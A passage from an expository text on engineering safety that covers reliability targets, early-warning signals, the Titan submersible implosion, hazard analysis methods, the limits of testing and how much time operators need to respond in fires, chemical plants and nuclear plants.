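Suppose the highest yearly load on a beam averages 60 units, the beam's strength averages 97, and the standard deviation of the difference between them is 10. Then β = (97 − 60)/10 = 3.7, and the yearly probability of failure, P, is about 1 in 9,300. If the average strength is 102 and the standard deviation stays the same, β rises to 4.2 and P falls to about 1 in 75,000. About 5 percent more strength therefore makes the beam roughly eight times less likely to fail.

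The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body, publishes a model code that other codes can draw on. Its chapter on how safe structures should be, JCSS's *Target Reliability*, proposes these yearly values, which it calls tentative:

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences of failure | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β = 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
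| Normal | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | β = 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

Failure typically has minor consequences for farm buildings and masts, moderate ones for offices and apartment buildings, and large ones for hospitals and main bridges. JCSS regards moderate consequences at normal cost, with a β of 4.2, as the most common case.

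The chapter says that a structural element likely to collapse suddenly should have a higher reliability than one whose collapse gives people time to act. It gives no separate number for this, but treats the type of failure as one of the things that determine the consequences. Roughly, if sagging lets nine out of ten people leave a building in time, a building that gives no warning would have to collapse a tenth as often to kill no more people on average. That is about the difference between reliability indices of 3.7 and 4.2.

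This is a sensible way to set reliability targets, but the targets cover less than they seem to. JCSS excludes failures caused by human error or ignorance, and its values are for structures as designed, not as built. It also recommends a *lower* target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. A designer working with a new material may therefore know least about how it will fail and also find extra safety hardest to afford.

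### Systems close to a tipping point

The warnings described so far come from something visible or measurable in a particular part. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that a more general sign may precede changes as different as a clear lake suddenly turning murky, an abrupt shift in climate and an epileptic seizure. If the cause is a gradual loss of stability, the system should recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before it tips, a pattern called critical slowing down.

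The usual picture is a ball in a valley. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge. As the valley gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. An observer can tell that the valley is flattening from the ball's movements alone.

In a simple model, a fraction α of each disturbance is left at the next measurement, when new random noise with variance σ² is added. The variance of the measurements is then

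σ² / (1 − α²)

If half of each disturbance remains (α = 0.5), the variance is 1.3 times that of the noise. At α = 0.9 it is 5.3 times, and at α = 0.99 about 50 times. So as the tipping point approaches, the fluctuations should grow, and so should the similarity between one measurement and the next, which statisticians call autocorrelation.

Something like this happens in structures too. As the load on a slender column grows, the column vibrates more slowly when tapped. In an ideal column, the frequency falls to half its unloaded value at 75 percent of the buckling load, and to zero at the buckling load.

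But a large enough shock can push a system into a different state while it is still stable, like a ball kicked over a ridge from a deep valley. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010) that this happened during the last ice age, when Greenland repeatedly warmed by several degrees within decades. They searched an ice-core record for variance and autocorrelation rising together, as they should when a system loses stability. A rise in variance alone would not have been enough, because stronger noise can cause one without any loss of stability. They did not find the joint rise, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the jumps, which would make them very hard to predict.

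The climate scientist Niklas Boers later reported in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* (2018) that there were signs before some of these warmings, so the question about Greenland remains unsettled. Either way, a system that has shown no slowing down may be far from a tipping point or one large shock away from disaster, and the method can't distinguish the two. To be useful, it also needs a long run of measurements from before the transition and a trend that becomes clear early enough for people to react.

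### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,840 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded during the descent and killed all five people on board. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describe how OceanGate relied on sensors to detect when an unproven hull was wearing out.

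The main part of the hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder five inches thick with a titanium dome at each end. OceanGate staff considered ultrasonic inspection impractical or impossible, and the coating and outer panels made it impractical to look for cracks from outside. Instead, eight acoustic sensors picked up the sound of tiny cracks forming, and 16 strain gauges measured how the hull deformed. A screen in front of the pilot turned yellow after 30 loud events in one dive and red after 50. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, set these limits, and no employee could explain to the U.S. Coast Guard how he chose them. He also refused an audible alarm.

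According to the NTSB, OceanGate assumed that a deteriorating hull would gradually become as noisy as its earlier hulls and models had been, so the company could retire it in time. It had little basis for assuming such a long P-F interval, because it had made the earlier hulls and models differently. The first full-size hull had cracked in 2019. Of two later one-third-scale models, one imploded at a pressure equivalent to a depth of 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail.

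The company then switched to curing the cylinder as five one-inch layers and gluing each to the next. It never made a model this way and never tested such a hull to destruction, so it had no recording of what one sounds like before it fails. Calculations based on perfectly regular fibres put the implosion depth at about 7,500 metres, but the real cylinder had wrinkles, pores and gaps in the glue. In a pressure chamber it withstood the equivalent of 4,200 metres, only 9 percent deeper than the wreck.

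Experts gave different opinions of the monitoring system. In 2018 a consultant on acoustic sensing wrote to OceanGate that it should be able to detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. An engineer from the University of Washington told the U.S. Coast Guard that the data could help decide before a dive whether the hull was still fit to go, but that the system was not designed to predict a catastrophic failure *during* a dive. A Boeing engineer testified that buckling, in which the wall bends out of shape, would not necessarily set off an alert. The NTSB thinks the hull probably failed by local buckling.

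On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of dive 80, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of activity, and some strain gauge readings jumped. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

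OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. After the accident, the NTSB plotted it against depth, and a change was obvious. Up to dive 80, the strain had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, it followed a curve near the surface and a straight line only further down. This would be expected if some of the glued layers had separated and moved independently until the water pressed them together. The wreckage supports this explanation, because a piece of the innermost layer had glue that was rubbed flat, which must have happened before the implosion.

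So there was a usable cue 11 months before the implosion, and very little of that judgment depends on hindsight. The investigators did know the outcome when they looked for the cue, and without a test to destruction nobody could have said how many dives the damaged hull had left. (It survived two more to the full depth of the wreck.) But plotting deformation against load is a standard method, everyone could hear the bang, and people on board the first hull had heard cracking before an employee found the crack in it.

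On the dives after the bang for which records survive, the alarm that OceanGate was counting on never came. The system reset its count of events on each dive, so it ignored earlier damage, and it was off between dives. Titan spent part of the following winter uncovered in a car park in freezing temperatures, and in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles over open ocean. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered further damage at some point after dive 82 but could not determine how. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that three of the eight acoustic sensors had probably not been working since the 2022 season. The former director of engineering said that all eight worked, but three of them registered nothing significant during the bang, while the other five recorded very loud signals.

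On the last dive, Titan sent a routine message at 10:47:02 that it had dropped two weights. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's reconstruction, it imploded seven seconds later. The implosion destroyed the data from that dive, so nobody knows whether the screen had turned yellow or red. Even a correct alarm would have had to come early to be useful, because the ascent from the wreck took about two and a half hours. Ascending reduces the load on the hull, but the damage on dive 80 occurred during an ascent, probably because the falling pressure let the layers spring apart.

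The U.S. Coast Guard lists "excessive reliance" on the monitoring system among the primary causes of the accident, along with the design and testing of the hull. The engineering experts it interviewed all agreed that such a system should never be the only way to judge a carbon-fibre hull. Nuclear engineers who rely on a leak as a warning have to calculate when the pipe will leak and when it will break, and they keep the containment building in case they are wrong. OceanGate had not measured when its hull would first show signs of failure or when it would break, and the passengers had no second barrier between them and the sea.

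## How far can analysis foresee accidents that have never happened?

Before Titan imploded, it had no fatal accidents to learn from. To find dangers before anyone gets hurt, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. There are many methods, and the dangers engineers find depend partly on where they start looking.

### One tank, four methods

Suppose a pump fills a closed tank with a flammable solvent, and nothing has ever gone wrong with the tank. A level sensor sends its readings to a controller, which stops the pump when the tank is 90 percent full. If the pressure gets too high anyway, a relief valve should open. An operator in a control room starts each filling and sees the level on a screen.

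In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, what each failure would do to the system and whether anyone would notice. For example, a tank's level sensor might stick at a low reading, so that the pump keeps running after the tank is full. The tank's relief valve might stick shut, which nobody would notice until the pressure rose. FMEA is good for finding hidden faults like this one, because engineers have to consider even the parts that normally do nothing. But if they consider only one failure at a time, they can easily overlook combinations, and they are unlikely to find an accident in which nothing breaks.

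In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the process line by line, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to look for departures from what the designers intended. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls it probably the most widely used technique of its kind in the process industry. For the pipe between the pump and the tank, "reverse" might lead someone to ask what happens when the pump stops. If the tank stands higher than the pump, solvent could run back and spill from a hose that a driver has just disconnected. An FMEA would probably not list this, since every part is working.

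A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. For our tank to burst, the pump must keep running when the tank is full *and* the relief valve must fail to open. The pump keeps running if the sensor sticks *or* if the switch that cuts the power jams. Suppose the sensor sticks in one filling in 1,000, the switch jams in one in 2,000, and the relief valve fails one time in 100 when the pressure rises. If these failures are independent, the probability of a burst per filling is about

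(0.001 + 0.0005) × 0.01 = 0.000015

At 100 fillings a year, that is about one burst every 670 years. The owner can also use the calculation to decide what to buy. A relief valve that failed a tenth as often would cut the risk by 90 percent, while a switch that never failed would cut it by only a third.

Now suppose the solvent leaves a sticky residue, and that one in five of the sensor failures comes from residue that has also glued the relief valve shut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that people had assumed to be independent. The probability per filling becomes

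0.0002 + 0.0013 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021

or one burst in about 47 years. It is easy to add the residue to the tree, but somebody has to think of it first.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that come from poor control, whether or not any part breaks. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets. For each command, such as "stop the pump", they consider whether it could be missing when needed, do harm when given, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. They then look for reasons a person or machine might give an unsafe command, such as a false picture of a tank's state.

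Suppose operators switch off the automatic stop when they rinse the tank, because rinsing means filling it to the brim. If the screen doesn't show that the stop is off, the operator on the next shift may start filling the tank and rely on the stop. The tank then overfills, although every part works as designed and both operators have followed their instructions. An STPA team should find this problem, because they have to ask what the second operator believes and why. But the analysis won't give them probabilities, and they may miss the problem if they leave the rinsing crew out of their diagram.

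In practice the methods overlap more than this. An experienced HAZOP team might well ask about rinsing, and an FMEA team could notice the residue.

### How much do analysts find?

In 1980 a Danish chemical company and the Risø National Laboratory tried several methods of risk analysis on a new methanol distillation unit (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982, *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*). The team began with a HAZOP, which led to 12 design changes. They then went through the 15 steps of the operating procedure and considered what would happen if the operator did each one too early, too late or to the wrong object. This led to 23 more changes, partly because nobody had written the procedure by the time of the HAZOP. A 20-minute check against a list drawn from about 2,000 accident reports revealed one more hazard.

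The team counted about 200 significant sources of hazard. Checks on the finished plant revealed about 20 more that nobody could have seen on a drawing, so the team estimated that its desk work had been about 90 percent complete. One problem found in the trials involved a weighing machine. It stopped the filling of a drum at 100 kg, as intended, but the pipe then drained into the drum and the pointer moved on to 107 kg. If the operator pressed the button again, the drum kept filling, because the machine reacted only when the pointer passed the 100 kg mark.

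In the last days of testing, the team found a more serious problem. Their rule was that no single failure should release any liquid, but a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve under the kettle and let out boiling methanol. They had found this problem once before, but nobody finished fixing it because the note about it was ambiguous and other changes had partly dealt with it.

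The 90 percent figure is accurate only if the final checks found everything the desk work had missed. The team wrote their report just after the plant started up, and said that only several years of operation would show how well they had done.

Another way to test a list of hazards is to have a second team make its own. The UK Ministry of Defence could do this when two contractors competed to supply the same equipment for a land vehicle. They worked from the same requirements and spent almost the same number of hours on several related safety tasks. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that halfway through the work, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with only 22 on both lists. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and its list left out inadequate ventilation. Some of the differences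 between the lists came from the contractors' designs.

Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch some, tag them, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. If two teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, and N₁₂ of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

At the end of the project, this gives an estimate of 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47 hazards. The two lists together contained 46, and each contractor had found roughly 85 to 88 percent of the estimated total.

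The formula works only if the teams search independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, as Caseley and colleagues warn. Suppose there are 40 easy hazards that every team finds and 20 difficult ones that each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding. Each team will then list about 42 hazards, about 40 of them in common, and the formula will give a total of about 44 when the true number is 60. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may well have missed the same hazards.

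The contractors also sometimes judged severity differently. They agreed on how bad the consequences could be for 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two, one contractor expected negligible harm and the other a catastrophe. Most of the disagreements had a good reason, such as one design using more toxic materials.

Hazard identification methods do worst when they are checked against real incidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank, and judged which of the contributing factors analysts would have found with four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA. They judged that analysts would have found 55 percent of the factors overall, with 66 percent for physical factors, 49 percent for human ones, and 33 percent for management and information.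 Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnoses were the hardest to find.

These judgments could be wrong in either direction. Hindsight may have made some factors seem easier to find than they would have been beforehand. But designers had presumably already removed many obvious hazards from these plants, and those could not show up among the incidents.

All three studies are small, and two date from the 1980s. None followed an analysed system through years of use to see which accidents the list had missed, which would be the most informative comparison. They also count hazards or contributing factors, and a list with 90 percent of the hazards may not cover 90 percent of the expected harm, since a serious hazard such as the valve under the methanol kettle counts as only one item among more than 200.

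### Why testing can't fill the gap

Running a system to see whether it fails is a good way to find common failures that analysts may have missed, but the amount of testing needed to find rare ones soon becomes impractical.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and has come through n trials without a failure. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one for which such a clean run had a 5 percent chance:

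(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting no deaths at all from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a risk of death above about 1 percent, but that may still be far too high for removing a gallbladder.

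The same rule applies to hours of operation. Regulators want some critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

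Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

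They also worked out how much a clean record promises about the future. Assume that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, averaging over the possible rates gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. It must run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

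Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all of this knowledge when estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. But someone who wants to claim a million hours of failure-free operation after testing for 1,000 must have expected close to a million before testing, and that belief needs its own justification. A developer's good record justifies it only weakly. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and all n systems it produced have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90 percent, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

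Engineers can sometimes learn more from a test by making it harsher than real use. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load too. They can't get the same assurance with software, which can handle a million inputs correctly and then fail on an odd combination of values. Tests also have to resemble real use, and they can easily fail to, as when Boeing tested a fuselage that was new and dry.

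Testing can still support strong claims about some systems. A program that handles one input a day in service may run through thousands of days' worth in a few minutes on a test bench. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that simulation had made far more extensive testing possible. The weak point is then more likely to be the test equipment or the program that decides whether each answer is right. They thought their main conclusion still held, but some of the targets had become stricter. Twenty years earlier, the target for the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell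 B had been at most one failure in ten million demands, while the target for a newly proposed British reactor was one in a billion.

### Black swans and perfect storms

In 2007 the essayist Nassim Taleb made "black swan" a popular name for an extreme event that nobody saw coming. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has tried to make the idea more precise. He calls an event a black swan if it is extreme and surprising relative to what particular people know and believe, and he distinguishes three types:

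- **Unknown unknowns** are events that nobody knows about, including scientists. The solvent in our tank might react with a new sealing material in a way that no chemist has ever observed.
- **Unknown knowns** are events that the analysts don't know about but someone else does. The maker of the relief valve may have a drawer full of complaints about sticky residue.
- **Dismissed events** are on the analysts' list, but they consider them too improbable to matter. They may have written down "sensor and relief valve fail together", multiplied two small numbers and moved on.

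Unknown unknowns are the only type that no analysis could foresee at the time, and they are the most likely to come as a fundamental surprise. Asking the valve's maker would reveal the unknown known, and questioning the assumption of independence might bring the dismissed event back into the analysis. Many famous surprises, like the changed permissions at the American hospital, seem to be of these more manageable types. Before the Fukushima accident, for example, geologists had described the deposits of a great tsunami that struck the same region in 869.

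Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, contrasts black swans with "perfect storms" in a 2012 article. The name comes from a 1991 Atlantic storm in which several weather systems merged. A perfect storm is a rare combination of things that people already understand, so the uncertainty is mostly about chance, whereas with a black swan it is mostly about missing knowledge. If our sensor and relief valve failed on the same day for unrelated reasons, that would be a small perfect storm, which the fault tree covers. Paté-Cornell complains that people in industry and government have used both phrases as excuses for doing nothing until an accident happens.

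She has a point, but understanding every factor doesn't mean that analysts can list every combination. Perrow's normal accidents are perfect storms in this sense, and a large plant has too many possible combinations for any team to examine one by one.

### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts combine many fault trees into a model of a whole plant and estimate how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do. The best-known early example is a 1975 study of American reactors led by Norman Rasmussen. No large reactor of the kind he studied had melted down by then, so his team had no accident rate to look up. They instead built their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, for which there were some records. The best argument that PRA can deal with unprecedented accidents is that a new accident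 may be a combination of failures that have each happened many times before.

Woody Epstein, who carried out probabilistic risk assessments (PRA) himself, doubts that the results deserve much trust. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, he argues that the models have grown too large for anyone to review and deal almost entirely with known disturbances. Organisations then choose a probability, such as one in a million, below which they accept the risk. He regards this as a bet that nothing below that probability will happen. He also cites Herbert Hecht's finding that the failures left in well-tested software come disproportionately from rare conditions and tend to have worse consequences. Epstein thinks the same is true of well-run plants.

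This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that careful plants are more dangerous. If a plant has 99 ordinary accidents for every bizarre one and its managers prevent 98 of the ordinary ones, half of the remaining accidents will be bizarre, but there will be no more bizarre ones than before. The staff of a very safe plant should still not assume that the next emergency will resemble the ones in their manuals. In Hecht's data, all of the software that failed under three rare conditions also failed, perhaps less severely, under two, and three-quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one. Testing rare conditions singly or in pairs may therefore reveal many of the faults behind more complicated failures.

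Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults as infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that it is useful to calculate how little we can justifiably claim about a flight control system. Aven also accepts probabilities but wants analysts to say how strong the knowledge behind them is, because "one in 10,000" may summarise decades of valve records or one engineer's guess.

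Engineers do not believe that everything can be foreseen, although critics sometimes accuse analysts of believing that they have thought of everything. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects to a version of this charge by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. She says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything can be foreseen, and that if risk assessments assumed this, the calculated risk should be zero. But the number a PRA produces, like the NRC's precursor figures, normally covers only the accidents that somebody listed, and a reader can easily mistake it for the total risk.

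The difference can be large. Suppose the analysts calculate that the known routes to a disaster have a combined probability of one in a million per year. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that they have missed a route with a yearly probability of one in 1,000. The overall probability is then

0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

This total is 11 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible omission. Making every pump and valve in the model twice as reliable would barely change the total.

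Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) seems to be a good tool for comparing designs and for analysing rare combinations of conditions that people have measured, but a very low accident probability for a whole plant mostly reflects confidence that the list of possible accidents is complete. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. Epstein still recommends doing a PRA several times, because he thinks people learn more from building and questioning the model than from its result. An owner who can afford either a more precise calculation or a second team with a different method, but not both, should usually hire the second team.

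## How much warning does a prepared response need?

Finding a hazard beforehand lets people prepare a response, but the response helps only if they can finish it before the harm becomes irreversible. The condition is

required time < available time

where both run from the first usable cue. This sounds obvious, but engineers need to estimate both times before anything has gone wrong, and people don't take the same time on every occasion.

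### Escaping from a fire

Fire engineers compare the available safe egress time with the required safe egress time. The available time lasts until smoke, heat or toxic gas would stop people from getting out. The required time is the time it takes to detect the fire, raise the alarm, start moving and reach safety. Engineers measure both times from ignition instead of from the first cue, which adds the same delay to both and so doesn't affect the comparison.

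Suppose a hall holds 300 people and has two doors, each one metre wide. A detector takes 60 seconds to sense the fire and the alarm sounds 30 seconds later. People then spend 120 seconds working out what is going on and collecting their coats. About 1.3 people a second can get through each door, so the hall takes 115 seconds to empty. The required time is

60 + 30 + 120 + 115 = 325 seconds

If the smoke becomes dangerous after 420 seconds, everyone gets out with about a minute and a half to spare. But if the fire blocks one of the doors, the hall takes 231 seconds to empty and the total time needed to escape rises to 441 seconds. About 27 people would still be inside when the smoke became dangerous. A clear spoken announcement that started people moving a minute earlier would get everyone out in time, even with the door blocked.

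Some fires leave far less time. In 2003 a band's fireworks ignited foam on the walls of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, and 100 people died. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that people near the dance floor had about 90 seconds from ignition before conditions would disable or kill them, and by then the alarm in our hall would only just have sounded.

### Runaway reactions

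In a chemical plant, the process safety time is the time between a failure and the harmful event it would cause if nobody and nothing intervened. An operator has only part of that time to respond, because the instruments take time to show the problem and the remedy takes time to work.

Suppose the cooling of a reactor fails. An alarm sounds as the temperature passes 75°C, when it is rising by 2°C a minute, and at 95°C nobody can stop the reaction any more. At a steady rate that would take ten minutes. But reactions speed up as they get hotter, and if the rate of heating doubles with every 10°C, the time is only

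(10 / (2 ln 2)) × (1 − 2⁻²) ≈ 5.4 minutes

If the thermometer lags by half a minute and the emergency cooling takes two minutes to work, the operator has less than three minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act.

Setting the alarm at 70°C would add three minutes of warning, while the last five degrees before 95°C take only 45 seconds. An early cue is therefore worth much more than a late one. But if the temperature sometimes reaches 70°C in normal operation, the operator will get false alarms and may stop taking them seriously. A common rule of thumb in the process industry is that a company should not count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard unless the operator has at least about ten minutes to respond. If there is less time, the company should install an automatic safeguard.

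### When nuclear analysts may count on an operator

Nuclear regulators have long argued about how much warning is enough. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, a history of the question, some pressurised-water reactors of the 1970s relied on operators after a pipe break. The emergency pumps first drew water from a storage tank, and the operators had to switch them to recirculated water before the tank ran dry. The larger the break, the less time they had.

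ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an American industry standard, turned the condition into a test that designers apply on paper. If a safety action passes, the safety analysis may count on an operator to perform it. Otherwise the designers have to automate the action or redesign the system. The test allows more time for human response when the event is rarer. For a single action, the allowance can be about 7 minutes after a fairly common disturbance and 26 minutes after one of the rarest accidents that the design has to cover. German regulators have used a simpler rule, under which the safety systems must be able to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from operators. Both rules let operators act sooner, but the plant has to be safe if they don't.

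In 1982, NRC staff estimated the value of automating more actions. They assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later. The staff warned that a more specific analysis could change their ranking of the issue by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without adding any requirements, citing better training and symptom-based emergency procedures among its reasons. These procedures shorten the time operators need by telling them how to respond to what the instruments show, so they can start to act before they know which accident is happening.

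The current edition of the standard, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track these times. That seems wise, since a new control panel or a locked door can slow an action years after the original analysis. NRC guidance gives replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that can warrant a new review of the operators' role.

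Analysts estimate how long operators have to act by simulating the reactor on a computer and delaying the action until the fuel would be damaged. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) applies this method to three emergencies at the Krško plant in Slovenia in which operators might have to start a backup water supply or an emergency cooling system by hand. In all three, the operators had more time than they needed. The extra time helps even a crew that acts promptly, because it gives a colleague or the shift supervisor time to notice and correct a mistake.

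Part of the available time goes on physical work. Whitehead (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, subtracts this first:

time for diagnosis = maximum time − time to act

In his example, several faults have left a boiling-water reactor without cooling water. The last hope is a valve that has failed to open, and the crew has 80 minutes to have someone open it with a hand crank. If walking there and turning the crank takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), the crew has an hour to work out that they need to do this.

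### How long crews take

An hour may not be enough, because some crews need longer than others and any crew may be slower than usual on a given day. Analysts describe this variation with a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed a fault after a given time.

The best-known curve belongs to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann published in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. For a single abnormal event, its middle curve has these values:

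| Time since a clear sign of trouble | Probability that the crew has not diagnosed it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

The numbers are round enough to suggest that they were estimated rather than measured. The handbook gives an uncertainty of a factor of ten in each direction for the values at 10 to 30 minutes and a factor of 30 after that. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) say in the first volume of their report that the curve came mainly from expert opinion. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) describes THERP's data overall as judgment plus sparse measurements, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry.

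Weston and colleagues tried to do better with a training simulator for the LaSalle plant in Illinois. They first asked instructors and operators to rate how hard various events were to recognise and evaluate, hoping to make one curve for each level of difficulty. The ratings were inconsistent and bore little or no relation to how long crews took. The team then dropped the ratings and timed crews in the accidents that seemed most likely to damage LaSalle's reactor. They sorted the crews' actions into ten groups of similar tasks and fitted a curve to the times in each group.

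They saw the failure of the ratings as a problem for every method that relies mainly on judgment. The worry is fair, but rating an event's difficulty is a different task from estimating how long a crew will need, so the THERP curve could still be roughly right. Simulators also have a weakness, because crews enter them knowing that something is about to go wrong.

Another method based on simulator data, HCR/ORE, starts from the median time that crews need for a particular task, meaning the time within which half of them respond. An early version adjusts the median for experience, stress and the quality of the control panel. An experienced crew takes 22 percent less time and an inadequately experienced one 44 percent more. A serious emergency adds 44 percent and a poor panel 78 percent. If a task normally takes 5 minutes, an inexperienced crew with a poor panel in a serious emergency would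 have a median of

5 × 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.78 ≈ 18 minutes

The measurements that support the shape of the HCR/ORE curves are not public, so outsiders can't check them. The method also assumes that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time. At Three Mile Island, however, the crew left a stuck valve open for more than two hours because they misunderstood what was happening.

The choice of curve can greatly change the calculated risk. Kancev and Hausherr took 25 operator actions at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland, where they work, and replaced THERP with HCR/ORE for the diagnosis part. The calculated frequency of core damage fell by about a third. The probability of failure fell from 1.4 to 0.34 percent for one action and rose from 0.45 to 5.3 percent for another, a slow task with a median time of about 110 minutes under HCR/ORE. THERP uses the same curve for quick and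 slow tasks, so it probably underestimated the probability of failure for the slow one.

SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, uses multipliers instead of a curve. In the version that Kelly and Boring (2009) taught to NRC staff in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, analysts start with a 1 percent chance that a diagnosis fails. They multiply this by 10 if the time is barely adequate and by 0.1 if there is extra time. If the time is inadequate, they treat failure as certain, as does the NRC's guidance on reactor fires.

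*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC's newest method, which separates running out of time from making a mistake. It also treats the available time as uncertain, since nobody knows exactly when the fuel will overheat or the smoke will reach the stairs. The analyst estimates a range for the time available and a range for the time required, and the method calculates how often the required time would be longer. The NRC has applied this method even to a confined-space emergency with only 60 seconds available.

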